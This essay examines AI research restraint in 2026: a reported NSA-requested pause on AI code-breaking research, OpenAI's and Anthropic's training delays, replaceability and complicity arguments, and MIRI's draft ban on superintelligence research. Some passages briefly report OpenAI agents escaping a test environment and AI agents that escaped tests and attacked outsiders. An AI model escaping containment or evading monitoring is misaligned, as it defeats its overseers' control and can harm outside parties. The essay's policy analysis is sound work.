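A simple model shows when early discovery helps. Suppose that people need 18 months to replace a code once they know about a flaw in it, and that an adversary would find the flaw on its own after 24 months. Exposure is the number of months during which the adversary can break a code that people are still using:

exposure = *D* + 18 − *B*, or zero if this is negative

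*D* is the month defenders learn of the flaw, and *B* is the month the adversary becomes able to exploit it. The last column assumes the adversary records everything from the start, so it can eventually read any message people sent before they replaced the code.

| What happens | Defenders learn (*D*) | Adversary can attack (*B*) | Code replaced | Exposure | Months of recorded messages lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
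| Defenders find the flaw now and keep it secret | 0 | 24 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Defenders find it now, but it leaks the first day | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| A pause delays the discovery by 6 months | 6 | 24 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| A pause delays it by 12 months | 12 | 24 | 30 | 6 | 30 |
| Defenders learn only from the adversary's attack | 24 | 24 | 42 | 18 | 42 |

An immediate leak causes no more exposure than never looking for the flaw, because in both cases people spend 18 months replacing a code that the adversary can already break. The leak makes those months come sooner, but the adversary can read fewer recorded messages. If the adversary is certain to find the flaw anyway, defenders risk little by looking for it.

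Suppose instead that there is only some chance, *p*, that the adversary would ever find the flaw while people still use the code, and that a discovery by the defenders would leak at once with probability *q*. The expected exposure is then 18*q* months if the defenders look and 18*p* months if they don't. With a 20% risk of a leak and a 60% chance that the adversary succeeds alone, looking reduces expected exposure from 10.8 months to 3.6. But if the adversary had only a 10% chance of succeeding alone, looking would double expected exposure from 1.8 months to 3.6, and the defenders should not look unless they can keep the results safer. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence that others can find them too and is therefore a reason to look.

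The model also gives a pause some support. Because the adversary needs six months longer than the replacement, defenders can wait six months before looking for the flaw and still avoid any exposure, although they lose more recorded messages. After that, each month of pause adds a month of exposure. The real figures are unknown and may leave no time to spare. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If the adversary needed three months to find the flaw, even an immediate and perfectly secret discovery would leave 15 months of exposure. Mowshowitz expects the gap to be closer to a year, which would leave six months.

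The public warning on 2 December also made further research on breaking RSA and elliptic curves less useful. Finding a flaw early is valuable mainly because it persuades people to start replacing a code. Once they have started, finding another flaw gives them much less of a head start, though it could help them decide which systems to replace first. A pause on attacking these older codes is therefore easier to justify after the warning. This reasoning does not apply to post-quantum codes, because nobody is preparing to replace those.

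### Finding a flaw without building the attack

Research on breaking an encryption method usually goes through several stages. Researchers may first notice an unexpected pattern, then show on paper that it weakens the method, and finally write a program that recovers real keys. Defenders can start replacing the method as soon as they have good evidence of a weakness, so the later stages often don't give them a longer head start, but do make a leak of the research more harmful.

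Suppose researchers have a convincing outline, and an adversary who stole it would need ten more months to turn it into a working attack. If the outline leaks on the first day, the adversary can attack from month 10, and exposure is 18 − 10 = 8 months. If the researchers had finished the attack before it leaked, exposure would be the full 18 months. If nothing leaks, exposure is zero either way. So if people will act on the outline, finishing the attack risks ten more months of exposure without protecting anyone.

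Organisations may not act on a warning alone. Replacing encryption is expensive, and an organisation that has heard many warnings about quantum computers could easily put it off. If organisations waited nine months because nobody had shown them a working attack, they would finish in month 27, three months after the adversary was ready. In that case, some refinement of the attack might be worth the risk.

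The events of December suggest that publishing an attack often isn't necessary to get companies to change their codes. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, sped up their move to newer codes although nobody had published an attack. Google may have known more than it said, so this evidence is limited. The vague warning also did harm, since the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell dramatically. But researchers can make a warning more convincing without giving anyone a usable attack. They can run the attack on a deliberately weak version of the code, as with HAWK, or let a few independent experts check the mathematics in private.

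No sharp boundary separates finding a flaw from refining an attack on it. To decide how urgent a flaw is, researchers need to estimate how much computing power an attack would take, and finding a faster attack may improve that estimate. A reasonable rule would be to stop when more work would no longer change what defenders should do. Someone who knows that a code will probably fail within two years can already tell people to replace it, and making the attack cheap enough for an ordinary criminal would not improve that advice.

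A complete stop could also end the tests companies run before releasing a model, and they might then release one that finds flaws for anyone who gets past its safeguards. The rule for finding and refining is more useful here, because testers can show that a model can find weaknesses without having it finish a new attack.

### Whether the NSA should decide

A company can be right to pause even if the agency that asked it to had no right to ask. If a result is likely to leak and defenders already have their head start, the company has good reasons to stop, whoever points them out. The NSA's legitimacy matters when companies stop because the agency says so, without being able to check its reasons. It would matter even more if the reported proposals became binding rules.

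There is a serious case for companies deferring to the government. The NSA may know how close other countries are to breaking a code, which no company can find out for itself. VandeHei describes the agency as the only one in the federal government with the skills and staff to handle an unexpected encryption crisis. A single decision for all companies also avoids the unilateralist's curse, since otherwise the company least worried about leaks would decide for everyone. Mowshowitz, who sees large risks in every option, fully supports letting the government make the rules, arguing that somebody has to and the government is best equipped.

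The main objection is that the NSA has a conflict of interest. It is supposed to protect American communications, which usually means repairing flaws, but it also spies on foreign ones, which is easier when nobody repairs them. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, recalls two cases in which the government's wish to read messages weakened encryption. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, a device that would have encrypted messages but let government agencies hold the keys. Blaze found a serious flaw in it, and the administration eventually abandoned the proposal. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA had secretly influenced a NIST standard for generating keys, which NIST later withdrew.

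Blaze could expose the Clipper Chip's flaw because he was free to attack a system that the government wanted people to trust. Under the rules that the NSA has reportedly proposed, a researcher at an AI company might need the government's permission to do the same today. If the NSA also got a "first look" at each new flaw, it could exploit the flaw before telling the people who could repair it, and outsiders would have no way of knowing how long it had waited. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose the flaws it knows about, but Soghoian argues that the procedure is biased. He also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses that the companies found, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer.

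In December the NSA urged people to stop using the weak code, which is some evidence against the worst suspicion, that it mainly wanted to keep the flaw for spying. VandeHei writes that the agency issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. But the advice was aimed chiefly at the American government's own sensitive systems, so an agency that wanted to protect its own side first would be expected to give it too.

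Secrecy makes these doubts hard to settle. The political theorist Dennis Thompson has argued that a democratic government may keep secrets as long as citizens can openly debate the rules under which it keeps them. On this view, the government can legitimately hide the details of a flaw, since people can understand and accept the reason without knowing the details. Hiding the pause itself is harder to justify. There was a good reason in October and November, because news that several companies had suddenly stopped work on encryption would have revealed that they had found something. That reason largely disappeared on 2 December, when the government announced the discoveries. Since then, any secrecy about the pause mostly prevents people from asking who ordered it, what it covers and when it will end.

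It is also unclear how free the companies were to refuse. VandeHei reports that the administration has privately rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". A company that needs the government's goodwill to release its products may treat a request as an order. A court could at least review an order issued under a published law.

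The people affected live all over the world, but the NSA answers only to the American government. A hospital in Brazil may use the same encryption as one in Ohio, but its patients have no vote in American elections. One of Reuters' sources said the government might even classify some non-American cryptographers' own work, so that they could no longer read it. The clearance rule would exclude people for their nationality rather than for carelessness, including many of those best able to judge whether a pause was still justified.

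Soghoian's alternative is to let NIST speak for the government and to brief independent cryptographers, who should then be free to discuss what they learned. NIST would be a better choice than the NSA because breaking codes is not part of its job, though its history with the NSA's standard shows that it needs independent critics too. The cryptographers could confirm that the flaw exists without publishing it, check that the people who can repair it have the details, and say publicly whether the reasons for the pause still hold. The pause would also need a fixed end date, so that the NSA would have to make its case again before extending it.

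## Companies that slow their own research

The US government reportedly asked for the pause on code-breaking research. In the second half of 2026, AI companies also slowed some work on their own initiative and proposed limits that would bind their rivals too. They delayed research or set conditions for continuing it, but none of them gave up a line of research. The standard objection to such restraint, known as the replaceability argument, is that another company will do the same work anyway, perhaps less carefully.

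### Delays, waits and a letter

OpenAI slowed down first, when it paused training after the Hugging Face attack. It also shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September its agents escaped from a test environment again, and it paused training a second time. Kahn (2026) explains in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the first attack were insufficient.

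Anthropic slowed its research without an accident to prompt it. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said Anthropic needed the time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour fits human intentions and values. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

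Another of Anthropic's measures concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental rule that requires the company to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research. Amodei wants a law making every company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

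Employees had made a more general request in July in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,386 people at leading AI companies eventually signed. It warned that AI capabilities might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research everywhere at once, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It did not ask the employees' own companies to stop.

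### A limit in terms of prediction

On the day Amodei published his essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Their post, *People must remain in control of the future*, presents the limits as a way to preserve human control while building smarter AI. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a company would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

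OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a pretrained model predicts text. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, also known as the pretraining loss:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text and *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

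Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, use figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. They calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. At the new rate, a limit that had looked a year away would be about seven weeks away.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data but doubted that it could support a limit by itself. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure takes no account of reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, gives figures for four OpenAI models, with a general index of capability beside the loss:

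| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different abilities, and GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but is weaker than o3. Kaplan also objects that companies could change their loss by adjusting how they train or test a model, and that a cap on loss would push them to use more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. He would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

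These objections show that loss can't be the only limit. But each extra measure gives companies something else to dispute, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have an interest in rules that restrict their competitors more than themselves. A flawed number that outsiders can check may restrain companies better than an excellent set of measures they never agree on. Companies can't even compare their losses directly now, because each tests its models on its own code.

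### Too weak or too convenient

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's post, called it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". This criticism is fair to the proposal as it stands, because nobody has set a limit that a company could break, but it is harsh on the principle, since a limit that moves only when safeguards improve is still a limit.

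Anthropic's plans drew similar criticism. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed them as a first step. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is far too short to allow this without an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to negotiate that agreement. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely.

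Other critics suspected that the delay was convenient for Anthropic. In the comments under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another noticed that the delay would end at about the time a new Congress was seated. Anthropic had also just listed its shares, raising $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

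The rise suggests that investors did not expect the delay to hurt the company much, but it is poor evidence about why Anthropic chose to delay. The company's training schedule from before the decision would be better evidence. The outside evaluators Anthropic has begun to admit could check whether a run was really due to start in November.

The delay may have been right even if Anthropic hoped for good publicity. A restaurant that closes to repair a gas leak does the right thing whether or not it also wants to impress the inspector. Motives matter more for predicting what a company will do next time, when it may lose customers by slowing down and get no good publicity for it.

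### Two or three days

Lifland's group estimated how much Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median answer was two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the 42 days that Anthropic gave up. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The estimate assumes that Anthropic's research and development continues while pretraining waits. Its staff can keep improving their methods and start in January with better ones than they had in November, so the company makes up most of the lost time. The estimate also depends on a model of how fast AI can improve itself. The group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that AI would probably be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed its development. That forecast relied partly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice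 as fast as it used to. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, so the estimate of two to three days is imprecise.

The 14-day wait may achieve more than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up. Lifland estimates that it would postpone fully automated AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay can be longer than the wait because the wait applies again to each new model. Even so, a 60-day wait would gain only 126 days, far short of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped to gain from pacing. Researchers would continue working with the previous model during each wait, and that model would be only slightly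 worse.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland is right, the delay was a smaller sacrifice than Amodei's description suggests, because Anthropic will recover most of the time. But Anthropic said it wanted to train the model under better security, and a forecast of when dangerous capabilities arrive does not measure whether it succeeded. Six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the next model were ready on the day originally planned.

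### If we don't, someone else will

The estimate of two to three days is not good evidence for the replaceability argument, which is about what rivals would do if a company stopped. Lifland attributes the delay's small effect mainly to Anthropic carrying on with its other research.

If a company three months ahead of its rivals stopped for good, they would reach its current position in about three months. That delay is too short for Lifland's purposes but might be enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software. A company in third place might gain no time at all by stopping. The argument is therefore weakest for the leading company, which also has the most to lose by stopping.

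Some risks grow with each additional company that takes them. Suppose three companies each train a powerful model, and each has a 10% chance of having its weights stolen. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. If one company waits until its security is nearly perfect, the chance falls to about 19%, even if the others change nothing. A company that can't protect a model therefore has a good reason not to train it yet, whatever its rivals do.

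A stronger version of the replaceability argument is that a careful company should keep developing AI because a careless one would otherwise get there first. One commenter under StanislavKrym's post supposed that things have about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic develops the technology quickly, but only 60% if anyone else does. The commenter argued that, given those odds, it would be a mistake for Anthropic to stop alone.

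The comparison assumes that Anthropic will win if it stays. If it has only a one-in-three chance of being first, the chance of a good outcome is 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 60%, or about 67%, so staying adds about 7 percentage points rather than 20. If competition from Anthropic also makes its rivals hurry, and this lowers their chance of a good outcome from 60% to 50%, the total falls to 60%, the same as if Anthropic had left.

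Nobody knows the real numbers, but the last supposition is plausible. Amodei himself writes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic has reduced overall risk by showing that responsible practices are possible and getting other companies to copy them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic also leads others into a race for superintelligence, and that its standards are still woefully inadequate. Whether Anthropic should have entered the race depends largely on whether it has done more to improve standards or to speed up the race, and the company is not well placed to judge that impartially.

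### George and the keener chemist

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism*. George is a chemist with a new doctorate, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that if he refuses, the job will go to another chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the work with more zeal. By taking the job, George would support his family and slow the research.

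Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, seems to require George to accept. Williams thought he should refuse. In his view, each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what we fail to stop other people doing. George has also built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons. If he must abandon it whenever other people's plans change which choice has the best consequences, his actions no longer express his convictions, which Williams called an attack on George's integrity.

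Amodei's case for Anthropic resembles the older colleague's argument. But that argument relied on George doing the job less enthusiastically than his rival, and Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world. If George became the laboratory's most productive chemist, the argument would fail unless he also persuaded the other weapons laboratories to behave better.

The argument from integrity applies to George only because he already believes the work is wrong. Amodei believes that AI can bring great benefits and that people can build it safely, so building it does not betray his convictions. Integrity therefore gives only people with doubts a reason to hold back, and it can't settle whether their doubts are justified. A company, unlike its employees, also has no life to build around its convictions.

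Critics have also called such refusals self-indulgent, since George avoids taking part while somebody else makes worse weapons. Williams did not treat integrity as absolute. In a companion example, a traveller named Jim can save 19 prisoners from execution by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thought he should probably do it. Integrity is best understood as a reason that the lives at stake can outweigh. George can be fairly sure that the weapons research will continue, but much less sure that taking the job and working slowly would save anyone, so his reason to refuse remains strong.

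### Taking part in a joint harm

A person with no convictions to betray can still be complicit. The philosopher Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for harms they intentionally help cause together, even if no one person's contribution made a difference. Thousands of airmen took part in the bombing of Dresden in 1945, and the city would still have burned if any one of them had stayed behind. If that excused each of them, nobody would be responsible for the bombing.

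Kutz's argument is a good answer to someone who says that her work on a dangerous project doesn't count because the company would have hired someone else. But it depends on the project being wrong, which is what people dispute about capability research. Complicity is easiest to establish where a particular practice is indefensible, such as training a model that the company knows it can't secure. An engineer who works on that model shares responsibility for the risk, even if the company would have replaced her.

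The employees who signed the July letter can keep working for the companies they want to slow down without being hypocrites. A person can vote for higher taxes without sending the government extra money, because the benefit comes from everyone paying. Similarly, an engineer may think the whole field should slow down while doubting that her own resignation would help. This defence applies only if her complaint is about the overall pace, not if she believes her own project would be wrong even if nobody else were doing anything like it.

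Andy Matuschak, a researcher and designer who invents tools that help people learn and think, works outside the big AI companies. In his 2023 personal essay *Ethics of AI-based invention*, he asked how he should decide whether to build inventions with AI while worrying about where the technology is going. Someone in his position doesn't train frontier models, and the field would change little if he stopped. But an appealing invention can bring the companies customers and give other people ideas, so he still has a little influence. He may also be freer than an employee to use an older model, keep a risky idea to himself, or work on a problem that doesn't need AI.

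Researchers whom companies compete to hire may have more influence through a single choice. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they rejected which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few have done so, he reports, the other companies almost always take more interest in that practice. Amodei is not a neutral source, and Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite such practices partly to fit in. Still, if Amodei is even half right, the replaceability argument is wrong about these researchers, because the company they turn down learns why they refused, even if it fills the vacancy.

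### Precedent and bargaining power

The replaceability argument is based on the difference between how much research gets done with and without one company's participation. It doesn't account for how that company's restraint affects what others decide later.

A delay can set a precedent. Once one leading company has postponed a training run because its security was inadequate, regulators can ask its competitors whether their own security is better. Lifland likes the 14-day wait partly because it lets a company practise a method of slowing down before it is urgently needed. But the precedent can be too low. If six weeks comes to count as a generous pause, a company that ought to stop for a year may stop for only six weeks.

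Publishing information can make later agreements easier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the figures OpenAI published show competitors more clearly where the company stands, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. Anthropic published its own loss curve less than two weeks after METR analysed OpenAI's. Anthropic might well have kept its curve private without OpenAI's example.

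Restraint can strengthen or weaken a company's bargaining power. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each would rather race than slow down alone. If each waits for the other, they will race. Either company can make a joint slowdown more likely by promising to slow down if its rival does, and it gives up nothing unless the rival agrees. But a company that has already stopped unconditionally has nothing left to offer in return for its rival slowing down, and the rival may move ahead.

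Conditional promises only work if each company can tell whether the other is keeping its word, which is why the employees asked for technical tools. Such promises also give companies an excuse to delay. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI responded to the July letter by saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future". A company can repeat that for years while it waits for its rivals to agree. The best policy is probably for a company to take the precautions its own models require without waiting for anyone, and to offer to go further if others do the same.

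### The price of going slower

Slower research can delay medicines and other benefits. How serious this is depends on the length of the delay and on what people gain from it. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 100 years of AI's benefits. A six-week delay loses about 0.115 years of benefits, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.12 percentage points. A year's delay would have to lower it by more than one percentage point. This calculation is based on treating all benefits as interchangeable, but a patient who dies during the delay doesn't benefit from the survivors' greater safety.

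Anthropic's pretraining delay probably delays benefits by far less than six weeks. If the company makes up nearly all the lost time before dangerous capabilities arrive, it should make up most of it for useful ones too. It can't argue both that waiting is pointless because the delay has little effect and that waiting deprives the world of six weeks of progress. The pause in releasing models is different, because it keeps finished models from people who could already be using them.

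Slowing capability research can also hold back safety research. Anthropic argued in *Core views on AI safety* that safety researchers need access to frontier models, because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety methods work only on large models. There is a lot of truth in this. Researchers could not have learned how Mythos 5 behaves on the real internet by studying a model too weak to break into computer systems.

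But studying the strongest existing models doesn't require building stronger ones. Anthropic's researchers can spend the six weeks examining models they already have, with help from more colleagues. Outside groups such as METR also study frontier models without training any, though they depend on companies for access. The argument from safety research can also justify too much. Each new model will have dangers its predecessor lacked. If the need to study those dangers were reason enough to build it, the same reason would apply to the next model, however far safety research had fallen behind.

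The delay mostly keeps the company from learning what its next model can do, and it will learn that in January or later. The 14-day wait may even add to knowledge, because researchers can test a new model during that time but can't yet use it to improve others. This gives them two weeks to look for problems before the model starts to influence its successors.

The last drawback is that a company that falls behind may lose customers, researchers and influence over policy to rivals who take fewer precautions. This is a serious reason not to stop alone for years, but a much weaker reason not to delay for weeks. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If Anthropic slipped from first place to a close second, it would lose some of its ability to set an example, but it would also put less pressure on other companies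 to hurry.

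## Proposals to ban whole lines of AI research

The companies that slowed down in 2026 all planned to resume. Some people instead want governments to stop certain AI research everywhere, for decades if necessary, because they think it could lead to human extinction. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a ban on research that might create AI systems able to suffer.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) drafts an agreement for the United States and China to lead and other countries to join. It defines superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence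 until people can do so safely.

### What the draft agreement would restrict

An earlier proposal would have restricted computing power but not ideas. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, Aguirre (2024) called for hard limits on the computation anyone may use to train or run a neural network. He estimated that matching typical human performance on a wide range of intellectual tasks had taken about 10²⁵ operations, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

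MIRI's draft also limits computation. It prohibits new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve any run above 10²². The larger version of gpt-oss, which took about 5 × 10²⁴, would have been illegal to train. Article VIII then adds restrictions on research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or make the agreement harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

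- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or dramatically cheaper to develop
- methods of spreading training across many places, outside monitored facilities
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A new international body would sort this research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research under monitoring. Nobody could do prohibited research, and governments could not fund, host, teach or publish it. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. People could also keep using existing AI models.

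Each country would set up an agency to explain the rules to researchers, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. Inspectors could interview scientists, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Larger training runs could use only techniques from an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of illegal research. If sanctions failed, countries could sabotage or bomb facilities developing superintelligence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to support such a ban, including rewards for whistleblowers, AI review of companies' code and sting operations.

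No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and his co-authors admit that the political will does not exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a gradual route that starts with American and Chinese promises not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models the rivalry between great powers and finds that a moratorium need not be against a country's interests, though there currently seems to be little scope for one.

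### Why ban ideas as well as large training runs

A limit on computing power works only while dangerous AI needs a lot of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. Their draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. Sixteen of these powerful Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025.

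Sixteen H100 chips running at half their top speed would need about four years to train a model that takes 10²⁴ operations. After three years of algorithmic progress at the usual rate, the same chips could train an equally capable model in 54 days. After ten years, a single H100 could do it in under ten hours. Governments would then have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

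Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs little computing power from the start.

These are good reasons to think hardware limits will weaken, but banning research isn't the only response. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests that a worldwide pause in making AI chips might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without restrictions on algorithmic research. A pause would work only if the world doesn't already have enough chips to build dangerous AI, and that becomes less likely with every new data centre. It would also prevent harmless uses of new chips, but scientists would still be free to publish.

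### The argument from extinction

The moral case for such a ban runs roughly as follows:

1. This line of research carries a substantial chance of causing human extinction.
2. No gain in knowledge is worth such a chance.
3. Extinction would also end all inquiry, so even someone who cared only about knowledge should not take the chance.
4. People should therefore forgo the research.

The second premise is secure, since hardly anyone ranks knowledge above every other good. But many people who want superintelligence want it mainly to cure diseases, so the premise doesn't weaken their case.

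The third premise supports a delay better than a permanent ban. If people would otherwise make discoveries at a steady rate for 1,000 years, stopping all research for 20 years would lose 2% of them. That would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about two percentage points. But if a safe superintelligence could do a century of science in a year, never building it would lose far more knowledge than a 10% chance of extinction would. Scher and colleagues ask for a delay, though one with no fixed end.

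### How high the risk would have to be

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that they would have 1,400 if they always faced the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If building superintelligence has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it still lengthens the average life when

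(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

The formula compares building superintelligence now with never building it, while MIRI proposes to wait. If people die at a constant rate during the wait and have an average of 40 years left, a person has about an 88% chance of living another five years and a 61% chance of living another 20. If waiting would remove all the danger and Bostrom's other assumptions hold, a five-year delay would lengthen the average life only if the present risk is above about 11%, and a 20-year delay only if it is above about 38%. In Bostrom's own models, the best delay is usually less than ten years, but it is longer if the risk is very high and safety research is slow.

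A 10% risk would therefore not justify even a five-year delay if only the life expectancy of people now alive mattered. Bostrom deliberately leaves out future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing. Including them makes the case for delay much stronger.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent. A patient may accept a dangerous operation, but a surgeon may not impose one on eight billion people because it would lengthen the average life. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

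A ban also affects people without their consent, including dying patients who would gladly accept the risk for a chance at a cure. But Ross's distinction between harming people and failing to help them applies here. A company whose AI kills everyone has killed them, whereas someone who delays a cure has not caused the disease. Imposing a 10% risk of death on everyone therefore needs a stronger justification than postponing a possible cure.

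### Disagreement and very small risks

Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, but most gave a lower figure. Amodei has estimated a 10 to 25% chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, though people could survive some catastrophes of that kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a ban, think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

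These figures are judgements about something nobody has observed, but that is no reason to assume the lowest one is right. If half the experts say 20% and half say 0.1%, someone with no reason to trust either side more should put the risk of extinction at about 10%. The case for a ban, though, depends on how much it would reduce that risk. If secret projects or a war over enforcement would still leave a 7% chance of extinction, the ban would lower the risk by only three percentage points.

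The argument would prohibit far too much if any chance of extinction were enough to justify a ban. Suppose that humanity could otherwise expect another million years of inquiry. Stopping all research for 20 years would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by 1 in 50,000. Someone could claim that banning radio signals would lower it that much, because the signals might attract hostile aliens. Someone else could reply that the banned research might have helped us deflect an asteroid. When nobody has evidence for either probability, people can use such calculations to justify almost anything.

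A ban therefore requires some evidence of danger, such as a plausible account of how the harm would happen and early signs of it. The danger from AI meets this standard better than the danger from aliens, since AI agents have already escaped from tests and attacked outsiders. But Gardiner's precautionary principle would not clearly support a ban, because if Bostrom is even partly right about medicine, a ban would make people give up a great deal.

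### Thinking, teaching and publishing

*Why a research ban?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, concedes that no law can stop scientists from thinking about algorithms in private. But Article VIII would stop them from teaching or publishing what they work out.

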